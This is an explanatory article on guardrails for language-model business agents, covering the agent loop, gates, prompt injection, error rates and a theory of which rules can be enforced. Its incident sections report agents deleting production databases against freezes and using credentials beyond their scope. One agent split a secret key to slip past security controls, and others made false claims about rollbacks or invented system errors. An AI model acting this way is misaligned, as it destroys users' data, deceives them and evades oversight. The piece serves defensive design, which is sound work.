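# Guardrails for language-model agents in business: when they help, and what they can do when the model cannot be fully understood

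## What is a guardrail on a business agent?

Among companies that build with artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a check that inspects an AI system's inputs or outputs while the system runs, and that can stop it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. Companies now connect these models to their mailboxes, databases and bank accounts, and let them answer customers, change records, write code and pay bills. Nobody can fully explain why a given model produces one output rather than another. Guardrails are one way for a company to keep the model's mistakes from reaching its customers and accounts despite this.

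### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an assistant that handles invoices can work the same way.

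Suppose an employee of a small firm types, "Pay this month's invoice from the printer and let them know." The loop then goes like this.

1. The harness joins the employee's message to the firm's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to act: it names a tool and fills in the arguments. Here it is a request to search the mailbox.
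3. The harness runs the search and appends the invoice it finds to the text so far.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which now produces a call to transfer $1,800 to the printer. The harness makes the payment, appends the bank's confirmation and goes round again for the e-mail.
5. At some point the output contains no tool call, only a message to the employee that the bill is paid. The loop ends.

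This errand takes three tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

Guardrails are possible because the model can only write text requesting a transfer, while ordinary software, which programmers can read and change, makes the transfer. They are necessary because the model's next step depends on everything the harness has appended, and some of that text, such as the invoice, comes from strangers.

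The invoice assistant is a version of an example in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on what run-time checks can guarantee. Ray's assistant has tools for sending e-mail and transferring money, and it works under three rules. It must never e-mail personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further. A policy is a set of written rules like these, which a guardrail enforces.

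Some of these rules are easier to check than others. Checking the cap requires addition, and checking the revocation requires reading one stored value. Whether an e-mail contains personal data depends on what it means, so a person or a model has to read it and make a judgment, which can be wrong. Much of Ray's theory is based on this difference.

### Where a check can sit

A check can run at four points in the loop. It can examine the user's message before the model receives it, a tool result, such as the invoice, before the harness appends it, a proposed action before the harness carries it out, and the final answer before the user sees it. Commercial software supports all four. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, the manual for attaching checks to agents built on its model Claude, lists separate attachment points for a submitted prompt, a returned tool result,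 a requested tool call and a finished message.

A check on a proposed action has its own name, a gate, because it runs at the last point where the action can be stopped before it takes effect. A check on the final answer can keep an embarrassing sentence from reaching a customer, but it can't stop a payment the agent has already made. A check on the user's message can also come too late if a developer sets it up carelessly. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that this check can either finish before the agent starts or run alongside it to save time. The guide recommends the first option, called blocking, when starting the agent carries too much cost or risk.

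Sources name guardrails differently, which can confuse buyers comparing products. OpenAI calls a check on the agent's final answer an "output guardrail" and a check on a tool call a "tool guardrail". In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers on agent security, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) count checks on tool calls as output guardrails too. A vendor that promises output guardrails may therefore check each tool call, such as a payment, or only the agent's final answer.

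*MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, runs one checker on user input, another on tool results and a third on proposed tool calls. The first two look for planted instructions and can block them. The third looks for sensitive actions that the user did not intend, and asks for confirmation. It skips a batch of calls only if the company's own tool definitions mark every tool in the batch as read-only. If any mark is missing or malformed, it checks the batch, even if the tool's name sounds harmless.

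### Prompt injection

The check on tool results exists mainly because of prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or message that the agent wrongly takes as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV anyway. In the payments example, the hidden line would be in the invoice and might request a copy of the customer list.

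In SQL injection, a similar attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers largely solved that problem with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database can never execute what a visitor typed. David C argues that no such separation exists inside a language model. The firm's instructions and the stranger's invoice arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark the invoice as data, or train the model to give it less weight, and both lower the odds of a successful attack. A filter for known phrases helps less, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. He concludes that the risk may never go away entirely, and that designers should put more effort into fixed safeguards on what the system can do and less into keeping bad text out.

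That is a strong reason to care about the gate in particular, because a daily cap on transfers holds whether the request came from the employee, a planted instruction or the model's own error.

### What a check can decide

A guardrail can allow, block, rewrite or escalate an action that the model proposes. Suppose the daily cap is $5,000 and the firm has already paid the printer $4,200 today. The guardrail would allow another payment of $500. If the model instead proposes $1,800, the guardrail can block the payment. It can also rewrite the amount to $800, which stays within the cap but may leave the printer with a partial payment that nobody wanted. Or it can escalate, in which case the harness holds the payment until someone in the finance department decides.

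Real products use the same verdicts under other names. In Anthropic's manual, a check on a tool call can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or a fourth value that defers the call. It can also replace the call's arguments, and the manual's example redirects every file the agent writes into a sealed-off folder. If several checks disagree, a denial overrides any other verdict. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) adds a "warn" verdict, which still lets the action go ahead.

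Designers can choose what happens after a guardrail blocks an action. By default, the harness tells the model about the block. Anthropic explains that Claude receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the gate uses this message to tell the agent what to correct, for example that the user's ID is missing, and the agent may retry up to a set limit. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) instead ends the whole run at the first block. Retries let an agent fix honest errors such as a missing field, but they also give an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal another chance to get past the guardrail.

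Escalation also needs care. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that many guard systems can only answer yes or no, so they pass every case they cannot settle to the user. It proposes making "ask" and "refuse" separate verdicts. A guardrail should ask the finance department about an unusual but plausible payment, but it should refuse an e-mail sent after the user has revoked access, because the rule already settles that case.

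A check can also break down, so its designer has to decide in advance what happens then. In *AgentTrust*, an unreachable judge or an internal error leads to review by a person or a second policy. In the benign-skills experiments, a timeout counts as a block. Engineers call this failing closed. If a check fails open instead, payments go through unchecked.

### Who or what does the checking

Four kinds of checker are in use. A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code tests, such as whether an address is on the approved list. A classifier is a model trained for one sorting task, such as spotting personal data. A model judge is a language model that reads the proposed action and estimates whether it breaks the policy. A human approver accepts or rejects the action before the harness runs it.

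OpenAI uses the word "guardrail" only for automatic checks and calls the person's part "human review". But the approver acts at the same point in the agent's loop as a gate does. The harness records the pending call, saves the state of the run, and resumes from that state once the approver answers, even if that takes a day.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they miss whatever their authors did not foresee. In Yang's example, a filter that looks for the delete command "rm" fails if the agent first stores those letters under another name and then runs the stored name. Model judges handle rewording better. Kim and colleagues report that large language models generally detect attacks better than small classifiers do, but with more delay and computation. Many systems therefore combine methods. *AgentTrust* runs 170 fixed rules first and, if its optional model judge is switched on, uses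 it only for cases the rules leave ambiguous. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, a check of the agent's actions against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any guardrail that judges meaning will sometimes let a violation through or stop a permitted action. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 e-mails in a month, and 40 of them would send personal data to an unapproved recipient. The gate stops 36 of those 40, so its miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, is 4 in 40, or 10%. It also stops 48 of the 960 harmless e-mails, so its false-block rate, the share of permitted actions it stops, is 48 in 960, or 5%.

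These figures are invented, but they show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a gate. The gate handles 948 of 1,000 e-mails correctly, an accuracy of 94.8%. Allowing every e-mail would score higher, at 96%, but the firm would leak personal data forty times a month instead of four. Of the 84 e-mails the gate stops, 48 are harmless, so an employee who reviews them will find that most should have been sent.

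A firm can trade missed violations against blocked harmless e-mails by changing the guardrail's threshold. In Ray's account, a judge gives each proposal a score, and the gate blocks any proposal whose score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the gate miss fewer violations but block more harmless e-mails. At the extreme, it misses no violations because it blocks every e-mail. The two error rates at the threshold a firm chooses are the guardrail's operating point. Measured rates vary widely in practice.

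### Why not train the model to behave?

Developers also train models to keep following their original instructions when later text conflicts with them. Kim and colleagues describe methods for this and class them as hardening the model, separate from protection at run time. Training changes how likely the model is to propose a forbidden transfer, while a guardrail leaves the model unchanged and acts on the proposal. Yang presents the two as complements, since an outside check needs no retraining and can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes.

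An instruction in the prompt is not a guardrail either. An instruction never to pay anyone more than $5,000 a day is only part of the text the model reads, along with the invoice. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary, and the company warns that specific early instructions may be lost. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request, but the model can still fail to follow them. A gate runs in the business's own software, outside the text the model reads, so neither a summary nor a planted line can delete it.

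### Three meanings of transparency

Guardrails let a company act without a full explanation of the model. How much explanation it has depends on which of three meanings of "transparency" it uses.

One is knowledge of the computation inside the model, such as which internal steps turned this invoice into that transfer. The research field that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. Nobody has a full explanation for any current large model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, say this is because people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns. Agents are even harder to explain. Most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), and handling a mailbox is not that kind of task.

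Another is access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. A business may not receive all of it. In Bolin's sample data, OpenAI's server returns a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that the server can decrypt later. Anthropic lets developers choose whether to receive the text of Claude's thinking. Even the complete text may not match the computation that produced the action.

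The last is an action record, a log of the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results. A company can have this one today, because everything in it passes through the harness. Anthropic's manual shows how to log every tool call in a session. David C suggests that firms consider keeping the model's full input and output as well, and watch for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before one works.

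If the assistant pays the printer twice, the action record shows two transfers of $1,800, the times, the invoice, and the name of anyone who approved them. The written reasoning may contain a remark that the first payment seemed to have failed. The firm can't fully determine whether that remark had anything to do with the second transfer, because that depends on the model's computation. The gate on the daily cap doesn't need to know, since it works from the running total and the proposed amount. Even the model judge in the benign-skills experiments, which has to assess meaning, sees none of the agent's reasoning. It receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, and the details of the proposed call.

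## What goes wrong in use, and which failures can a guardrail catch?

A guardrail can stop a failure only if it receives the information that distinguishes the failure from ordinary work. Sometimes the tool call is enough, but often the guardrail also needs the user's request, the company's records or the source of a piece of text. The table sorts failures by cause, with the invoice assistant as the example.

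| Failure | Example | What a guardrail must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or needless tool call | The assistant pays the printer without checking whether the firm has already paid | The call, the tool's definition and the steps the task requires |
| Action beyond what the user wanted | The account is short, so the assistant moves money out of the tax reserve | What the user authorised and what the action would affect |
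| False statement | It tells the printer that the money is on its way, although the bank declined the transfer | The facts, from a source other than the agent |
| Injected instruction | It e-mails the customer list to a stranger because a line in the invoice requested it | The origin of the instruction, or the mismatch between the action and the user's request |
| Conflicting rules | It must explain late payments but may not mention the cash shortage, so it invents a bank outage | That the rules leave no honest answer |

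Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it does more than the user wanted, misjudges what the action will affect, follows a planted instruction, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice. The company argues that the defence in every case is to block the action, and a gate can indeed stop a deletion whatever the agent's reason for proposing it. But a gate on tool calls can't catch a false statement to a customer, which involves no tool call, or a step the agent forgot, which leaves nothing to block.

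### Wrong, missing and needless tool calls

Agents often omit steps. GuardianAgentBench (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) consists of 580 test scenarios in customer service, e-mail, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal knowledge. Each scenario has a user's request, up to seven tools with simulated replies, and one correct sequence of calls. The tools work normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, the researchers altered the replies by adding errors, planted instructions, several plausible matches or large amounts of irrelevant text, or by removing data. In one, a customer asks for a list of recent orders, and the tool returns three orders with a note that there are five. The agent should report that two orders are missing instead of inventing them.

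An agent passes only if both its calls and its final answer are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the agents and agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 74.8% of the time on its best platform. Its score fell from 82.3% on tasks that needed one round of calls to 51.2% on tasks that needed seven. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the kinds of error are still informative.

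Naik and colleagues sort the errors in tool use into five types:

- The agent leaves out a required call, for example by creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. This was the most common error for every model, at 36% to 57% of failures.
- It repeats a call that has already failed to help (20% to 33%).
- It picks the wrong tool (12% to 25%).
- It fills in an argument wrongly or not at all, such as a date in the wrong format (5% to 17%).
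- It makes the right calls in the wrong order (under 5%).

The paper concludes that stronger models tend to omit calls while weaker ones choose badly. Its figures only partly support this, because GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models, omitted calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro did.

The researchers then placed three checks in front of every tool call. One validates the arguments, one looks for a required tool that the agent skipped, and one looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. The paper describes these checks as rule-based, but each runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are model judges.

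Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 of the 580 scenarios on LlamaIndex, one of the three platforms tested. With them, 30 of its 151 failures became passes and 2 of its passes became failures, which raised its total to 457 and its pass rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across the six models, the gain ranged from 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt had less effect, changing the scores of the three strongest models by less than half a point in either direction, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5 points.

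The checks helped every model, but for Claude Opus 4.5 they did not prevent four in five of its failures. One likely reason is that they run only when the agent proposes a call. A check can detect that an agent proposing to create an event never looked for conflicts, but it never runs if the agent stops too early. A guardrail on the final answer might detect that failure, but answers can look right when the work behind them is wrong. In the business intelligence scenarios on LlamaIndex, GPT-5.2 Pro's answers satisfied the grader 90.5% of the time, while its calls did so only 74.0% of the time.

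The result warrants caution for two reasons. The same model built the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the outcomes, so the checks and the grading may share the same standard for a correct sequence. The paper's 0.5% "false positive rate" also counts only whole tasks that the checks caused to fail. If a check wrongly stopped a permitted call but the agent got it through on a second attempt, the task still counts as a success, so the false-block rate for single calls could be much higher.

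### Why a refusal should come with a reason

If a guardrail returns only "denied", the agent cannot tell whether the problem was the amount, the recipient or the whole action. It may repeat the call, give up on a legitimate task or try another way to get the same result. Giving a reason narrows down what the agent should do next, and is almost essential when the agent has skipped a step. If it tries to book a meeting without checking for conflicts, blocking the calendar event prevents a clash but does not get the meeting booked. The agent needs to be told to check for conflicts first.

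When Anthropic's guardrail blocks an action by its coding agent, it returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. This is meant to limit the disruption from false blocks, since the agent can usually recover with one retry instead of losing the whole session. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and calls in the user.

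It is still unclear how much the reason itself contributes, because Naik and colleagues' main experiments compare their checks with a safety prompt and with no defence, but not with a gate that blocks without giving a reason. Giving a reason also carries a risk, since an agent told that it must supply a user ID can make one up instead of looking it up.

### Actions beyond what the user wanted

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent began searching configuration files for other credentials after a login error. A third agent, told to "clean up old branches" of a software project, deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. All these commands were well formed,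 so a check on their arguments would have passed them. A guardrail can catch such actions only if it compares them with what the user said and forbids anything the user did not authorise. Anthropic built a classifier to do this check in the user's place.

Anthropic gives neither dates nor costs for these incidents, and it adapted the examples for publication. Two outside cases are better documented.

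Replit sells an online service in which an agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent had repeatedly been told to change nothing.

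The freeze was evidently just a written instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to change live data. If the software had simply made the database read-only during the freeze, the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted the instruction. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases among the fixes that Replit's chief executive announced. By October, Replit (2025) was also keeping deleted databases for seven days.

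A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes the software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and it removed the backups too.

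The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company.

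Several checks were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to his whole account. He blamed Railway for not offering narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that they existed, but conceded that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained this on the company's forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to another customer whose volume was deleted eleven days before Crane's. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software commands. PocketOS's rules against destructive actions were only in the agent's instructions.

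The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, so a gate that checked only the command could not have determined that the volume was in production. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove what the model computed. A judge that compared the command with the task could still have stopped the deletion, because nobody had requested one. A check could have caught the confusion between staging and production only by looking up the identifier in Railway's records. The 48-hour delay is the most dependable of the missing safeguards because it requires neither the comparison nor the lookup.

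Such accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and deleted it. Backups saved only part of the data.

Some overreach is also hard to recognise from its content. According to ITWeb, an OpenAI agent trying to obtain another team's work split a secret access key into pieces to get past security controls, then published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. A filter that searches for complete keys would miss the pieces. It would need to reassemble them or block the agent from publishing anything there.

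### False statements to customers

After the deletion, Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had also made up test results and data.

A gate on tool calls cannot catch this kind of failure. A check on the final answer can, but not if it only screens for tone, relevance and forbidden words, because "a rollback is not possible" would pass. The check needs something to compare the claim with, such as the company's own documents for claims about a product or refund policy, or the action record for claims about what the agent has done. If the agent writes that a payment went through, for example, the check can compare that with the bank's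 reply on file. Where the company has no record of the fact, a guardrail can at most hold the answer back or require the agent to say that it does not know. These failures can have legal as well as practical consequences, since a company may have to answer for what its chatbot tells a customer.

### Injected instructions

A guardrail can inspect the agent's proposed actions instead of screening incoming text, as Anthropic's classifier does. Suppose a file tells the agent to send its stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent proposes to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still catch the action because the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere.

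The method is weaker when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If an employee says "pay the printer's invoice" and a forged invoice carries the attacker's account number, the transfer matches the request. To stop it, a gate needs the printer's known bank details from a source that the invoice can't change. Anthropic also acknowledges that when the agent names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the name came from a real query or the agent made it up.

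### Rules that no honest answer can satisfy

Guardrails and instructions can also cause failures. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, by JPMorgan researchers Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), describes a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. The agent had to help customers, but it could not show billing data before they entered a one-time password, drop its role as a bank employee or reveal its rules. When a user without the password threatened that the connection "will die", the agent responded three times with what looked like a software crash. It returned to normal when the user offered the password. According to the researchers, no crash had occurred.

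The researchers then created the conflict on purpose. A program that controlled the agent's permitted steps left out the one step the customer needed, such as opening the billing page. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, with instructions never to hint that the agent should make something up. Over nine levels (0 to 8), the researchers added pressure and removed honest replies one at a time. At level 5, the agent had no billing data left to share and could no longer step out of its role. By level 7, it could not cite company policy or take back an earlier claim.

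At levels 0 to 3, the researchers counted no invented obstacles in 360 turns. Instead, the agent disclosed data from its prompt 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. These replies were honest, but a bank would probably not want the disclosures. Eight longer sessions of 60 turns each were split evenly between levels 5 and 7. The agent invented obstacles in six of them, in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. It told one customer that a "hand-off" between the main record system and the billing module was running late, although its prompt described only a loading screen. Elsewhere it cited audit restrictions, a 30-second timeout and "ERROR 502".

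Giving the agent correct information did not reliably stop it from fabricating. In six single trials, the researchers gave it the customer's real balance partway through. The agent used the figure if it had not yet invented anything, but ignored the figure after making up obstacles in several turns.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a bank's customers would meet the problem, because the study covers one older model and its sessions run longer than most service calls. The fabricating agents had also apparently received some encouragement, although the researchers describe the inventions as arising "spontaneously". The level 2 prompt permits plausible explanations, level 3 hints at strategies of this kind, level 7 supplies examples, and each level adds to the one before. Still, ordinary conditions can leave an agent without an honest reply. A database outage is enough if the company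 has forbidden the agent to break character, discuss its rules or send customers elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent say "I cannot do this" and pass the customer to a person. The results fit this idea, because the agent gave honest replies while it still had them available. Rodríguez and colleagues report that at level 5 only the compliance agent, out of five banking agents, did not fabricate, which they attribute to a formal manner that allowed it to say "I am not authorised to comment". But their appendix quotes an excuse that the compliance agent invented at that same level, so this comparison is weak evidence. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test an explicit permission to refuse. They recommend training models to admit an impasse, and warn that too detailed a refusal could help an attacker work out the hidden rules.

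A guardrail could compare an agent's excuse with the harness's log. If the agent blames a billing timeout but the log shows that the billing system responded, the excuse is false. It could also check whether the active rules permit any answer before the model writes one. Rodríguez and colleagues propose both checks but have tried neither. They also suspect that giving the agent reasons for rejections makes matters worse when no answer can satisfy all the rules, because the agent can learn from each rejection what kind of story the check will accept.

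### What incident databases show about frequency

None of these cases shows how often agents fail in business use. The totals in public incident databases differ widely. ITWeb reports 30 incidents since 2022 in the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records, 44 of which concern physical machines that do not use generative AI. The compilers count different things, so the totals can't be ranked or added.

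Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* acknowledges that its records sample public disclosures, not agent runs. If a database lists 50 deletions, that doesn't show whether agents made a thousand risky changes that year or a billion.

The numerator, the count of reported incidents, is also unreliable. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is counted only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure, someone reports it, and the database picks up the report and finds it within scope. A dramatic, unmistakable case easily meets these conditions, such as the reported deletion of a finished television season in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A slightly wrong refund is probably never reported outside the company.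 *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that databases that draw on the media also overrepresent large English-speaking firms. Trends are equally unreliable, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports rise with public attention to AI and may fall as failures become routine.

Railway's customer forum shows how much our knowledge of an agent failure can depend on follow-up. One customer wrote in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he had asked an agent to analyse a connection error and it had deleted his database. The thread has no replies, and a database built from press reports could easily miss it. Another customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that he had lost everything, but Railway's automated reply pointed out that his own screenshots showed the changes as discarded. Reports of well-known cases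 can mislead too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" that Railway reversed.

Databases can help a company see what can go wrong and choose what to test, but they are less useful for judging guardrails. Enkrypt AI says its *Agent Incident Registry*, the public site of the 487-record catalogue, records what an agent could access and whether a safeguard existed and worked. Yet the accompanying paper lists the agent's tool access as unknown in all 487 records. The companies that run the agents have that information in their own logs, along with the number of runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot study such logs while they stay internal. The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents. These reports may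 reveal more about causes, but they will not supply the number of ordinary runs.

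## Which rules can be enforced with certainty?

A fixed rule can give a company a guarantee that holds whatever the model writes, but only if ordinary code can check the rule before the action takes effect, using facts the code already has. The code will apply the rule exactly as written, including any mistakes.

### How a gate keeps a payment cap

Take the rule that the invoice assistant may not transfer more than $5,000 to any one recipient in a day. For each recipient and date, the gate stores the total it has let through so far. When the agent proposes a transfer, the gate adds the amount to that total. If the sum exceeds $5,000, the gate refuses the transfer and leaves the total alone. Otherwise the payment goes ahead and the gate stores the new total. Four proposed payments to the printer on one day would go like this:

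| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | Allow |
| $2,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 | Allow |
| $1,000 | $4,500 | $5,500 | Refuse |
| $500 | $4,500 | $5,000 | Allow |

The refused $1,000 does not count towards the total, so the last $500 still fits. The gate starts a new total the next day, so the date has to come from a clock the agent cannot set.

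The gate guarantees only that the rule is followed as written. A fraudster with two bank accounts could receive $5,000 in each without breaking the cap.

### The general condition

In a July 2026 preprint, Ray shows that a gate with correct facts can enforce with certainty exactly those rules whose breach shows up in a finite history that the gate can track.

Here, to enforce a rule means that the gate prevents every breach, whatever the agent proposes, and never blocks or alters any step of a sequence that obeys the rule. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a gate could prevent every breach by blocking everything.

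To state the result formally, let *P* be the set of all endless sequences of actions that obey the rule, and suppose there is at least one. A gate that decides before each action, and cannot undo it afterwards, can enforce *P* if and only if two conditions hold:

- For every sequence *x* outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that no continuation of the first *n* actions of *x* lies in *P*. In other words, every breach becomes final at some definite step.
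- Given the available facts, a program can decide for any finite history whether that point has already come.

If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks any step that would make a breach final. The first condition is necessary because, if a breach never becomes final at any step, each action could still belong to a sequence that complies with the rule. The gate would then have to allow every action, so it could not prevent the breach.

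For gates written in a practical rule language, Ray replaces the second condition with the more specific requirement that a simple machine with a fixed set of states, stored values and counters can recognise the permitted histories. The daily cap meets this requirement, using one counter per recipient per day. Much of this theory predates language models, and Ray credits Schneider (2000) with showing that monitors of this type can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected at a definite point. Ray's version covers agents whose actions carry data, such as amounts and names, and cannot be undone.

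### Why "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails

A gate cannot enforce with certainty a rule that the recipient must eventually confirm every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot recall the money. If it blocks the payment, it may block one that the recipient would have confirmed. Waiting cannot show that the rule has been broken, because a confirmation could still arrive later. Ray also shows that letting the gate rewrite actions does not help.

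The firm can change the rule instead. If the harness holds each payment until the confirmation arrives, the rule becomes "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which a gate can enforce. Some duties can't be changed this way. For example, a gate can't guarantee that the agent will eventually answer every customer, because it can only block actions, not make the agent take them.

### Why "contains personal data" needs a judge

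The rule against e-mailing personal data to unapproved recipients meets the first condition, because a breach is final once the e-mail is sent. It fails the second, because code cannot establish whether the text contains personal data. The gate must rely on a judge to decide this, so enforcement is not certain and its reliability depends on the judge's error rates.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that fixed rules catch little of the harm that depends on the content of an action. They applied rules about types of action, such as deleting or sending, to 571 recorded agent sessions that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe sessions (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe sessions involved problems such as privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice,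 which the type of action does not reveal.

A firm that needs certainty can choose a cruder rule, such as allowing e-mail only to addresses on an approved list. Code can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule will also block every harmless reply to a new customer who is not yet on the list.

### Checking the rules before using them

A rule that can never fire gives only the appearance of protection, so a company would like to know whether its rules can ever fire before it relies on them. Ray proves that for rich enough rule languages, no program can answer this question for every set of rules.

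The proof uses a language with two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so for any program one can write a rule that fires if and only if the program eventually stops. A tool that could always determine whether a rule can fire could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. A gate could still enforce such a rule step by step, even though no tool can always determine in advance whether the rule can fire.

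Ray then describes a restricted language in which the check is possible. Its counters never go down, and its rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, never with another counter. Each counter tracks either one recipient or one of a fixed list of overall quotas. For a cap of $5,000 in whole dollars, the tool needs to consider only 5,002 values of the total (0 to 5,000 and "over"), because how far the total exceeds the cap makes no difference. Since one recipient's total never affects another's, checking a single recipient covers them all. The search is therefore finite, and the memory it needs grows moderately with the size of the rule set (the problem is in PSPACE), although it may still take a long time. Daily caps, rate limits, login before access and "send nothing after revocation" fit this language. A cap that credits refunds does not, because the total would have to fall.

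The faults found in practice are more mundane. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate written company policies into gate rules. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no conversation could have got past that step. Another rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

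NOMOS therefore checks each proposed rule against the list of tools before using it. The check, which uses no language model or theorem prover, repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 rules proposed for an airline and 13% of the 53 proposed for a shop. One earlier rule looked sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its job properly. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying the rules over recordings of the agent working without a gate, which any company that keeps such recordings could do.

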